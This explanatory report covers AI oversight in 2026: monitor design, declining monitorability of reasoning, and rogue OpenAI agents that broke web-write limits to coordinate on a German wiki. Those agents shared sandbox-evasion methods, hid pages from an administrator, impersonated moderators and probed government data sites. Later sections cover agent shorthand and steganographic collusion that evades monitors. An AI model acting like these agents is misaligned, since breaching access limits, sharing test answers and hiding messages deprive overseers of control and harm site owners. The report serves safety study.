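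OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that now tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it does not rely on each researcher to build in a stop button. Tracking every job should also make OpenAI less likely to overlook a running model, as it did in July. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to decide to intervene, which may have accounted for much of the delay in September. In the clearest cases OpenAI no longer waits for a decision, so a job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

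The monitors now have four automated layers, followed by human review. The layers are, in order, probes that look for warning signs in a model's activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Designers usually arrange monitors this way because checks that need few resources can cover everything, while those that need more can cover only what the earlier checks flagged. The later layers can remove most of the false alarms, but they can't recover a case that the first layer missed.

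OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes monitoring part of a three-stage plan: research, use by employees, and release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees then use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models during both research and employee use. In principle, this closes the monitoring gap that let the July boards grow unnoticed.

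### How long visible reasoning can be relied on

Much of this system depends on agents writing down what they are thinking. One argument for trusting OpenAI's monitors, that its models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning, is weaker now than it was in March.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The technical paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

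In a test of what models can work out without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Models tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student six minutes at most. These times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics without written steps may not carry over to planning a break-in. But leaving a note for another agent takes very little thought, so an agent might do it without writing down why. A four-day project with hundreds of participants would be much harder to carry out without written reasoning.

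AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they would hide something without being told to.

A third experiment shows what a monitor can miss when it cannot read a model's reasoning. AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards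 off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend toward more undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies what affects the same two abilities, reasoning without written steps and controlling what the written steps contain. Models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their written steps. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning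 down. They still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

If they are right, developers have more control over one part of the problem than the other. A company could change its reinforcement learning or use less model-written text, but it is unlikely to give up better text prediction, the main aim of initial training. OpenAI also plans to use reward models, programs that score behaviour during training, to discourage misbehaviour. If these penalise an agent's written reasoning, they could teach it to hide its intentions, as Reid and colleagues warn. OpenAI discusses how to avoid this in its October account of the monitors.

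Monitors that read activations do not need written reasoning, which is a good reason to develop them now. Operators of groups of agents can also monitor the channels the agents could use to communicate. Agents in separate sandboxes can share a plan only if at least one of them leaves something where the others can find it, even if they do not write out their reasoning.

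## DSEWiki and other public sites: agent messages found by outsiders

OpenAI's agents also wrote to one another on the open web, where anyone could have read them. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader who now studies AI, went looking for traces of agents acting without permission. They found thousands of strange edits on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous ten years. On 4 September, they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They had collected about 18,000 posts by agents that called themselves OpenAI's, more than 15,000 of them on DSEWiki.

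### The task

The agents were working on a timed research test. Each had to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five, on the web. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes in which it could search, think and run experiments without knowing the next question. It had 65 seconds for a later question.

An agent with about a minute to find a statistic gains a lot from another agent that has already found it. This works only if several agents get the same questions. They seem to have done so, because agents named wiki pages after particular series, including one apparently about cashiers with master's degrees.

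OpenAI meant these agents to read the web but not write to it, and they found a way to write. It is less clear how so many of them ended up on the same obscure wiki, a question Willison (2026) raised in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* on the day the findings appeared. Every agent already used OpenAI's package server, but on the web they had millions of sites to choose from. Copies of one model may have searched in the same way and found the same place, or the model may have picked up the habit in training.

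### Thirty days on the wiki

The first known attempt by agents to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, on a site other than DSEWiki. Agents first managed to write on DSEWiki on 24 May, and began by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. An agent could make such a list purely as a memory aid, and OpenAI says many of these channels start that way.

On 16 June the activity increased sharply. Agents began to address one another directly, ask for answers and pool their results. They also tried to predict which questions they would get next and to find out when OpenAI would end their runs. On 20 June one agent posted a way around its sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another wrote that the method had worked.

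By then the wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages. On 19 June an agent noticed the order of the deletions and made a backup page where the administrator would reach it last. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators. DSEWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of what the administrator had deleted, although a few pages are lost for good.

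The agents stopped editing on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. The only later edits are from 1 and 2 July.

### Whose agents they were, and when OpenAI knew

The agents' statements that they came from OpenAI were weak evidence, since a language model can be wrong about who made it and anyone can type the same words. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which is consistent with the source being OpenAI or any other Azure customer.

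The wiki's public log of visitors' internet addresses provided better evidence. Addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity that collusion.wiki attributes to people at OpenAI. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many visits to a nearly dead German wiki in one day. The public evidence could not settle who ran the agents, but OpenAI has since confirmed that they were its own.

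The researchers also think that OpenAI probably stopped the agents, and the timing supports this. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adds some further evidence from the public records of a service that scans web links for security threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their web access, often to reach the same data sources as the agents on the wiki, and this activity collapsed on the same day that the wiki agents stopped. A decision by OpenAI would explain both, but so would the scheduled end of a test run. If OpenAI did stop the agents, the fix did not last, because Cable and colleagues found similar activity as late as 16 September.

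The public learned of the case because two outsiders found it by searching the internet, as Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. That title is too strong, because the administrator had noticed the agents by 19 June, and the visits suggest that someone at OpenAI had noticed by 21 June, four weeks after the first edit. The public evidence does not show whether a monitor, an employee or a complaint alerted the company.

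On 27 June, the day after the busiest visits, OpenAI's security staff recognised the message board on the package server but let the test continue. Nothing public shows whether they knew about the wiki, but if they did, this was the second improvised message board they had seen in a week.

### What the posts leave out

A wiki records what agents wrote but not who read it. The posts don't show how many agents copied an answer without posting, or whether a copied answer raised a score. The number of agents is also uncertain, because an agent could post under any name. The agent that reported success with the sandbox restrictions may have been mistaken, and only its transcript would show what happened.

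The four researchers had no transcripts or chains of thought for the wiki, whereas METR had both for the package server. They expect that the agents' reasoning would reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy.

They also could not tell whether the task was part of training or only a test, which OpenAI could check in its own files in minutes. Shared answers make a test's results unreliable, and in training they could also reinforce the habit of looking for message boards.

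### A separate group from the one on the package server

The researchers believe that the agents on DSEWiki were probably a different group from those that used the package server and attacked Hugging Face. The DSEWiki agents looked up statistics and could read the web, while the other group tried to break into software and was supposed to have no internet connection. The wiki had also been almost inactive for more than two weeks when the attack began on 9 July.

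This distinguishes the wiki clearly from the July boards, but less clearly from the first board on the package server, which was in use during the same weeks of May and June. Some agents on that board were also stuck on ordinary research tasks, including one that asked others for a protein database file.

The groups' behaviour may have had a common cause even if they never communicated. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and the request for the protein file appeared on the package server on 12 May. It would be quite a coincidence for two groups to invent the behaviour independently a day apart, unless the agents shared a model or had similar training. The link-scanning records also show agents working around limits on their web access by 6 March, and less certainly in November 2025, with methods that became more elaborate over time. Cable and colleagues say this is consistent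 with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it.

### The search for more sites

Other people soon looked for more sites that agents had used. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached 12 more websites, and a day later Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported at least ten. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had a list of at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class.

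These lists are weaker evidence than the DSEWiki archive. Most of the sites had only a few posts, and many of the finds had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read every message but usually could not tell which company's agents had written it. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

The search also found agents that were taking data and leaving messages. Kenneth DeGraff, a researcher quoted by Fortune, found that agents had collected other people's access keys, accidentally left on public pages, and used them to query an FBI website of public crime statistics.

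Cable and colleagues, most of them at the research lab Transluce and its partners, found three attempts by AI agents to hack public data providers in May and June. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the agents' tasks involved hacking. The agents were looking for figures, failed to get them in the normal way and then tried to break in. The researchers tied the second and third attempts to the DSEWiki group by their shared targets, methods and timing.

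A message on the wiki helps explain the Australian case. On 21 June, the second day of the two-day hacking attempt, an agent named ResearchHelperY asked for the institute's prescription figures for local areas in Victoria and for details that would help it retrieve them. The agent that asked may not be the one that tried to break in, but the message gives a motive that the institute could hardly have guessed from its own logs.

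Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but warned that the public records were incomplete. On 23 September, the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the agents reached non-public information. The two findings probably concern overlapping events. When outsiders find only failed attempts, successful ones may have left traces elsewhere.

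The same caution applies to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published a week later. It describes failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education's civil rights data site and Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. In these datasets, the researchers found no case where agents obtained non-public information. The Department of Education also checked its own systems and found no evidence of any impact, which is stronger reassurance because it could see records that Transluce could not.

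### Fifty-five websites and the missing records

The broadest survey came from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company whose staff spent 48 hours on public records of activity between March and September. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 October, gives the detailed results. Smalley reports that in an earlier post the company had counted 55 targeted websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

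Smalley's article says that agents accessed data from the 55 sites, while its headline says they attempted to. The company's own report describes successful access to some staging sites, which are working copies that an organisation uses to test changes before publishing them, and attempts to probe a wider set, so the incidents should not be counted as 55 break-ins. As far as the investigators know, all the data that the staging sites returned was public. OpenAI told the Financial Times that much of the activity was routine research using public information, which is compatible with the findings. No outside expert had confirmed the findings when Smalley wrote.

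More troublingly, Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had obtained sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or inaccessible. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of the company, said it was possible that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks. That is possible, but the missing records are poor evidence of it. Many web services delete all users' data after a short time, so an agent that picked such a service because it worked would leave the same gap as one that picked it to hide its activity. The agents' chains of thought might show why they chose those services.

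DSEWiki was a lucky exception because the old wiki kept nearly every edit and published its visitors' addresses. Without those records, outsiders would have had much less evidence of what the agents did there and almost no evidence that OpenAI had noticed.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the wiki shortly before or after OpenAI published its main account of the summer's events, a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research released their 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI wrote openly that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels and accessed other organisations' systems, but neither report explicitly mentioned the wiki.

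METR omitted the wiki activity because it fell outside the review period. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, and the agents had left the wiki by then. A thorough and honest outside review can still miss something important if the company under review chooses the dates.

OpenAI said the two incidents were unrelated. In a reply to Reuters, quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, the company defended its good faith by pointing to its work with outside experts and the incidents it had already disclosed. It called claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation "false".

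The researchers also think the groups were separate, so OpenAI may well be right about that. A company can't write a long public report about every stray edit its software makes, and the posts on DSEWiki did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. But these are better reasons for leaving the wiki out of a report on one security breach than out of a report that also explains why agents behave this way. OpenAI wrote in August that the attack came from a rare confluence of events. The wiki was directly relevant to that claim, especially if the groups were separate, because it showed that a second group of agents had set up a message board while working on a different task.

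Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had refused to answer some questions from US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, although it had reported to the European Commission. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. Another possible explanation is that companies answer more readily when the law requires it, which would also support the case for mandatory rules.

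The wiki was not the only case in which someone else told the public first.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on DSEWiki | By 21 June, judging by the visits | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Breach of Australian government sites | Mid-August | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |

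OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack once it knew. In the other two cases, no outsider had yet made the matter public, and OpenAI kept quiet for about eleven weeks in one and about five in the other. It therefore also knew of the Australian breach when it published its August report. It apologised to the Australian government on 28 September.

After the wiki became public, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events and started to release more information. On 25 September it said that agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It had found no use of the regulator's login credentials and no access to non-public information, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's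 chief executive, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. Transluce, an outside group, contributed by finding new details of the agents' activity on government sites and passing them to OpenAI.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 1 October. That is more than any of the outsiders' lists contained, so the public traces probably showed only part of what happened. OpenAI says that a notification does not mean there was a security incident, and outsiders cannot tell how many cases were serious without knowing the reason for each notice.

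### The people who run the sites

None of these sites had agreed to host OpenAI's agents. On DSEWiki, an administrator removed pages by hand while the agents made new ones, averaging more than 500 edits a day. The administrator could see and delete what the agents wrote but could not stop the runs that produced it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has a security team and could investigate properly. After the first public reports, the Foundation searched its own records, and Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes what it found. Agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages without the disclosure and approval required for bots, and those edits were never published. Some of them were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Agents had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one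 Wikimedia service in May.

Wikimedia also runs Etherpad, a public note-taking tool, where agents that were probably OpenAI's kept notes about their tasks. The foundation found no evidence that the agents used the notes to coordinate. DSEWiki began similarly, with lists of links, so a site owner who finds a few harmless notes cannot know whether agents will later use the site as a message board.

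The foundation complained about how much work the investigation took, and Greig quotes it as saying that the burden "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". This seems fair, because OpenAI can search its own transcripts for a website's name, whereas the website's owner has to pick the agents out from all the other visitors, months later and with whatever logs it kept. Notifying the owners moves some of that work back to OpenAI, but only after the agents have visited. Wikimedia asked AI companies to act earlier, by running their systems so that site owners can easily identify them and choose how they interact with a site. At a Senate hearing the week before, members of both parties had raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

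## Emergence World: messages that are recorded but hard to understand

The researchers who found DSEWiki could read the agents' messages but had no transcripts. Emergence, an AI company in New York, had both the messages and the transcripts from the simulated towns it ran in 2026, because it operated the platform and every agent on it. Its reviewers still could not follow about half of what some of the agents wrote to one another.

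### The towns

Most tests give an agent one task and score it within minutes or hours. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that Emergence built to study agents over weeks. The agents share a town where they hold roles, earn and spend a currency, vote, and can amend the constitution that governs them. Each agent has several kinds of memory and more than 120 tools, including a web browser and a way to run code. The platform feeds real news and New York weather into the town in real time.

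Emergence has published two rounds of the experiment, which it calls seasons. Season 1 ran for 15 days, with fifty agents split across five towns. Four towns each ran on one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. The towns had rules, but nothing enforced them. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the Grok town lost all ten of its agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, though with little violence. In the mixed town, three agents survived.

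The findings about language come from Season 2, which put eighty newer agents in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each ran on one model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth was mixed. Emergence added a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system, and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation. 华尔街见闻's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* reports that in one scenario, agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models, or about 660 per agent per day.

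### What the reviewers could not follow

Emergence announced the Season 2 results on 15 September, and the Guardian published a story about the agents' language the same day. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a long blog post on the findings, includes some of the phrases the agents coined and gives the share of messages that human reviewers could not follow in the first days.

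| Agents' model | Messages reviewers could not follow | Example of a coined phrase | Meaning among the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | About 55% | – | – |
| OpenAI | About 50% | "clean null" | A confirmed absence of any signal, treated as evidence |
| Claude | Over 40% | "name-first" | Attaching one's own name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it |
| DeepSeek | About 20% | "forge-smith" | An agent that builds tools for others |
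| Mistral | Few | "the ledger remembers" | Past actions will count for or against you |
| Qwen | Few | – | – |

These shares depend on what the reviewers had read beforehand. Someone who opens a town's log on the third day is much like a new employee reading a team's chat, and would find some of the messages baffling even if people had written them.

The high early figures also suggest that slang was only part of the problem, since the agents had had little time to develop any. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a blog post about the results, distinguishes messages that the agents had compressed, messages built on shared metaphors, and messages full of technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. A reader can learn the metaphors by reading the history, but that does not help with jargon that refers to nothing.

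The models' writing habits may explain much of the gap between Gemini and Mistral, because the single-model towns had the same setup. But Emergence ran each town only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### "The ledger remembers"

A Mistral agent first used the phrase after finishing a piece of work, as a warning to its colleagues. The phrase meant that the town kept a record of what agents did, that others would consult the record, and that a reputation builds up over time. Another agent understood it and passed it on, and agents were soon using it without explanation. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports more than 5,000 uses. If all of them came from the ten agents in the Mistral town, each agent used the phrase about 31 times a day.

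At that rate it can't have carried much information. SmarterArticles compares it to a stamp. An agent that ended every message with it would add to the count without warning anyone.

The phrase's meaning is also easy to guess. Season 2's agents had trust scores that they could lose, so in their town it was close to a plain statement of fact. The most famous example of the agents' private language came from a model whose messages people could mostly read. Counting how often agents repeat a phrase shows how far it spread, but not whether an overseer can understand it.

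### How shorthand arises without a plan

Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, says that nobody instructed the agents to invent a language, and according to Baronchelli, nobody rewarded them for it. Some shared vocabulary is still likely because of how such agents work. Before each action, the software gives the model recent messages and stored memories, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives. Once a phrase is in that text, the model is more likely to use it again in its next message, which other agents then read. Shared phrases are also shorter than explanations. When everyone in a town knows that "cold read" means a check by someone with no stake in the outcome, agents have little reason to spell it out.

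*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a 2006 paper by Baronchelli and colleagues, studied a mathematical model of this process, the Naming Game, long before today's language models. Agents meet in pairs, and one offers a name for an object, inventing one if it has none. If the listener already has that name, both drop all their other names for the object. If not, the listener adds it to its list. No agent can see the whole group or choose for it, yet after enough meetings they all use the same name. Baronchelli later found that conventions also form this way among language models and among people who were rewarded when their names for a face matched.

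Emergence's towns are much messier than the Naming Game, and the results don't show the sudden shift to agreement that the 2006 paper described. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli wrote with Henry Price, gives better evidence on how phrases spread. It traces newly coined names through about 2.56 million messages from eight simulated towns (probably those of Season 2), 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names caught on more.

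This fits well with imitation and brevity as explanations. It also means that the phrases in the newspapers are the few that lasted, and a reader could easily think that whole conversations consisted of them.

Agents might also share a phrase because copies of one model write alike. Ten Mistral agents, for example, might all have been inclined to talk about ledgers from the first day. The study's follow-up experiments suggest that this is not the full explanation, because independent groups of agents settled on different labels for the same sort of featureless object. Testing whether it explains a particular phrase would require running the town again, which Emergence has not done.

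### Observability and understandability

Nitta concludes that "observability is not the same thing as understandability". Observability means that an operator can see what the agents write and do, and understandability means that someone reading the record can tell what a message means and what is likely to follow from it. Emergence had about as much observability as an operator can get, so better logging would not have helped the reviewers.

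Ordinary words with a new meaning are probably more dangerous than strange sentences, because a reviewer who is puzzled knows it and can ask for help. A reviewer who sees "clean null" may think a check found nothing of interest and move on, when the agents are treating that result as evidence for a decision. METR's investigators made a similar mistake when they read OpenAI's message board and took an agent's name for a stage of a project. A monitor that searches for suspicious words would also miss these messages, because they don't contain any.

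### Is it a secret language?

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) went beyond the finding in its headline. Fernández de Lis (2026) went further in the headline of *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, saying that the agents had invented the language to keep humans out.

Baronchelli replies that the study shows neither a new language nor a deliberate attempt to hide conversations. SmarterArticles calls the agents' style compression rather than a cipher, and tests this on the sentences that made the news. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A reader who knows that "cold hands" were independent reviewers can work out that the document went through three independent reviews and improved with each one.

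A DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" is harder to understand. Demurrage is a charge on idle money, and to ghost someone is to ignore them. The agent may have meant that the charge, together with what agents tell one another, creates a control that nobody can avoid. But that is a guess about what the "valve" was. SmarterArticles is right that the parts are recoverable, but they don't always reveal what the whole message means, and a reader would need the earlier conversation to be sure.

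Comparison with a 2017 Facebook experiment supports the less dramatic view. Facebook trained two agents to negotiate with each other and gave them no incentive to stick to grammatical English. Their messages turned into repetitive strings, the researchers changed the training, and newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI with a secret language. Those agents developed their habits through training, which changed the models themselves. Emergence used finished commercial models, so anything the agents learned from one another had to pass through messages, memories and other text in the town. A complete record should therefore contain everything a newcomer needs to learn the shorthand, apart from what the models had already learned in training.

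The record is too large for any reviewer to read in full. Season 2 used close to 50 billion tokens, although much of that must be the same text fed to the models repeatedly. A month's study may reveal what a message means, but a monitor that has minutes to decide whether to stop an agent may not be able to work it out in time. As far as anyone has shown, the agents were not trying to hide what they meant, so "secret language" is wrong about their purpose, but the practical concern that overseers may not understand the messages remains.

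According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers said the agents also tried to conceal their activity. This would not show that the shorthand served to hide anything, because agents can hide an action while writing plain English. Detecting deliberate concealment in messages requires separate tests.

### Testing whether a reader understands

Whether the meaning is recoverable is a question that an experiment could settle. A tester could take a message from the log and ask a reader to pick what the receiving agent did next from a list of, say, five actions, four of them taken from other moments. The reader would do this for many messages, sometimes with the message in view and sometimes without it. The value of the messages to that reader is

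$V = A_{with} - A_{without}$

where $A$ is the share of correct choices. The tester would then measure $V$ for a fresh reader, who sees only the message, and for an informed reader, who has the town's history or a glossary made from it. The readers could be people or models that had no part in the experiment.

If the agents use ordinary words with shifted meanings, $V$ should be low for the fresh reader and much higher for the informed one. If even the informed reader gains nothing, the message may be in a real code or it may be empty. To tell these apart, Emergence could restart a town from a saved point and replace the message with an unrelated one. A change in what the receiving agents did would suggest that the original contained information that readers missed. Emergence would have to repeat the restarts many times, because agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice.

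*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) challenges the common assumption that agents which coordinate well must interpret their signals in the same way. Two agents can attach different meanings to "cold read" and still coordinate until a case comes up where the difference matters. By the same reasoning, a reader might predict the agents' actions well despite misunderstanding their words. Those predictions may be good enough most of the time for an overseer who wants to know what the agents will do next, but they could fail in the unusual situations that oversight is for.

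Outsiders could not run even the simple version in September. Emergence had published its configuration files and interactive replays of the towns, but it had not yet released the full transcripts it had announced.

### Drift in controlled experiments

It is hard to tell what makes the language change in a town with banks, votes and staged crises. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a project, led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby, that studies the question under simpler conditions. Their platform, GlossoGen, sets up tasks that agents can complete only by communicating. In one task, a stranger finds a sick alien and must describe its colours and sounds to a distant doctor, who sends back instructions. The alien gets worse while they talk, so longer messages delay its treatment, and the agents face the problem repeatedly. In another task, a spot-the-difference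 game, agents under pressure developed their own language over successive rounds.

The setup discourages long messages, which Emergence did not do. It can show that pressure for short messages is enough to move agents away from ordinary English, but the towns suggest that agents may drift without that pressure. The project also studies how agents pass a language on to newcomers. This matters for oversight too because, as Schmidt Sciences notes, a person can't step in for an agent if they can't understand the conversation so far.

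In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), agents built on language models played referential games, in which one agent has to get another to identify an object. The objects were images unlike anything the models had words for, and the group came to share a set of invented "alien" words for them. These words are not in any dictionary, so the defence that agents only adapt ordinary English does not cover every case.

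People can still inspect invented words if the designers plan for it. 央广网's *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (2026) reports that researchers in Brussels and Namur had agents make up words for patterns in 37 datasets, from the chemistry of wine to measurements of planets outside the solar system. The agents adjusted each word's meaning according to whether communication succeeded. Every word is tied to a typical set of values in the data, so a person can look up what it stands for. The phrases that agents used in Emergence's towns had no such link to their meanings, although an operator could ask the agents to keep a public glossary and check whether they use the words as defined.

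### When agents exchange numbers instead of text

All these agents communicated in writing. An operator with access to the models' internals can instead pass one agent's activations (its internal numbers) directly to another. This avoids converting them to text and back, and it can preserve detail that the text would lose. The operator could log every number and have complete observability, but a person would have no sentences to read.

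Agents are unlikely to improvise such a channel the way OpenAI's agents improvised message boards. Agents that use a vendor's model through its ordinary interface send and receive text, so someone would have to build it on purpose. An operator can therefore refuse it, or allow it only where the savings justify losing a readable record.

Schmidt Sciences mentions recent methods for translating a model's internal states into ordinary language, which might help a monitor. These translations can be wrong, and they are harder to check than an interpretation of "three cold hands", because a reviewer can only go back to numbers, not to words the agents wrote. The prediction test would still work, since it measures only whether a translation helps a reader predict what the agents do.

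## Tests for hidden messages between models

Emergence's reviewers struggled with jargon that apparently arose by accident. Overseers face a different problem when a message is easy to read but also carries hidden content. Cryptographers have studied this since 1984, when Gustavus Simmons described it as a problem about two prisoners.

### The prisoners and the warden

Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and will stop the correspondence if anything looks suspicious. They need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. Encryption alone would not help them, because a page of scrambled characters would make the warden suspicious.

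The ordinary-looking letter is the cover text. The prisoners also need a shared key, a secret kept from the warden that the receiver uses to find the hidden content. Their method is undetectable if the warden can do no better than guess which letters contain hidden content. The warden wins by having good reason to suspect a hidden message, even without working out the plan.

The usual formal measure, which the cryptographer Christian Cachin introduced, compares two probability distributions. $C$ gives the probability of each possible letter when nothing is hidden, and $S$ gives it when something is. The relative entropy between them is

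$D(C \| S) = \sum_x C(x) \log_2 \frac{C(x)}{S(x)}$

where the sum runs over all possible letters $x$. If $D$ is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test can tell the letters apart, however clever the warden is. If $D$ is small, a warden who never accuses an innocent letter must miss at least a share $2^{-D}$ of the others.

Suppose that half of all ordinary letters mention the weather, compared with 60% of letters with hidden content, and the letters are otherwise alike. Then $D$ is about 0.03, and this warden misses at least 98% of the letters with hidden content. Relative entropies add up over independent letters, so for a correspondence of 100 letters $D$ is about 2.9, and the lower bound on the share missed falls to 13%. An operator therefore has a reason to keep agents' messages and analyse them together, even if each one looks ordinary.

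### The first threat model for language models

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gave the first full account of this threat for language models. Its experiments are dated, since the strongest model tested was GPT-4, but later work still builds on its framework. The framework replaces the prisoners with agents and the warden with a monitor, which may only read messages or may also inspect the agents' internal states and alter messages in transit.

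The paper also explains why agents might hide messages without anyone intending them to. Suppose a team scores 10 points for working as its designers want and 15 for colluding, but loses 20 if the monitor notices the collusion. Open collusion then earns −5 and hidden collusion earns 15. Training that rewards the score would favour hidden collusion, whether or not the agents have anything like a wish to deceive.

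In the group tests, GPT-4 agents evaded an overseer and coordinated about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues also tested whether models could agree on a key, which is an earlier step. Without communicating, GPT-4 and a copy of itself chose the same simple scheme about 56% of the time and the same complex one about 16%. They concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the models of that time.

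Agents that want to collude through hidden messages have difficulty agreeing on a scheme, because negotiating it on a monitored channel reveals to the monitor how to read the messages. They can avoid this if they have a private channel first or are similar enough to choose the same scheme independently, which gives copies of one model an advantage. METR had noticed how readily OpenAI's agents understood one another's terse messages.

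### What current models can do

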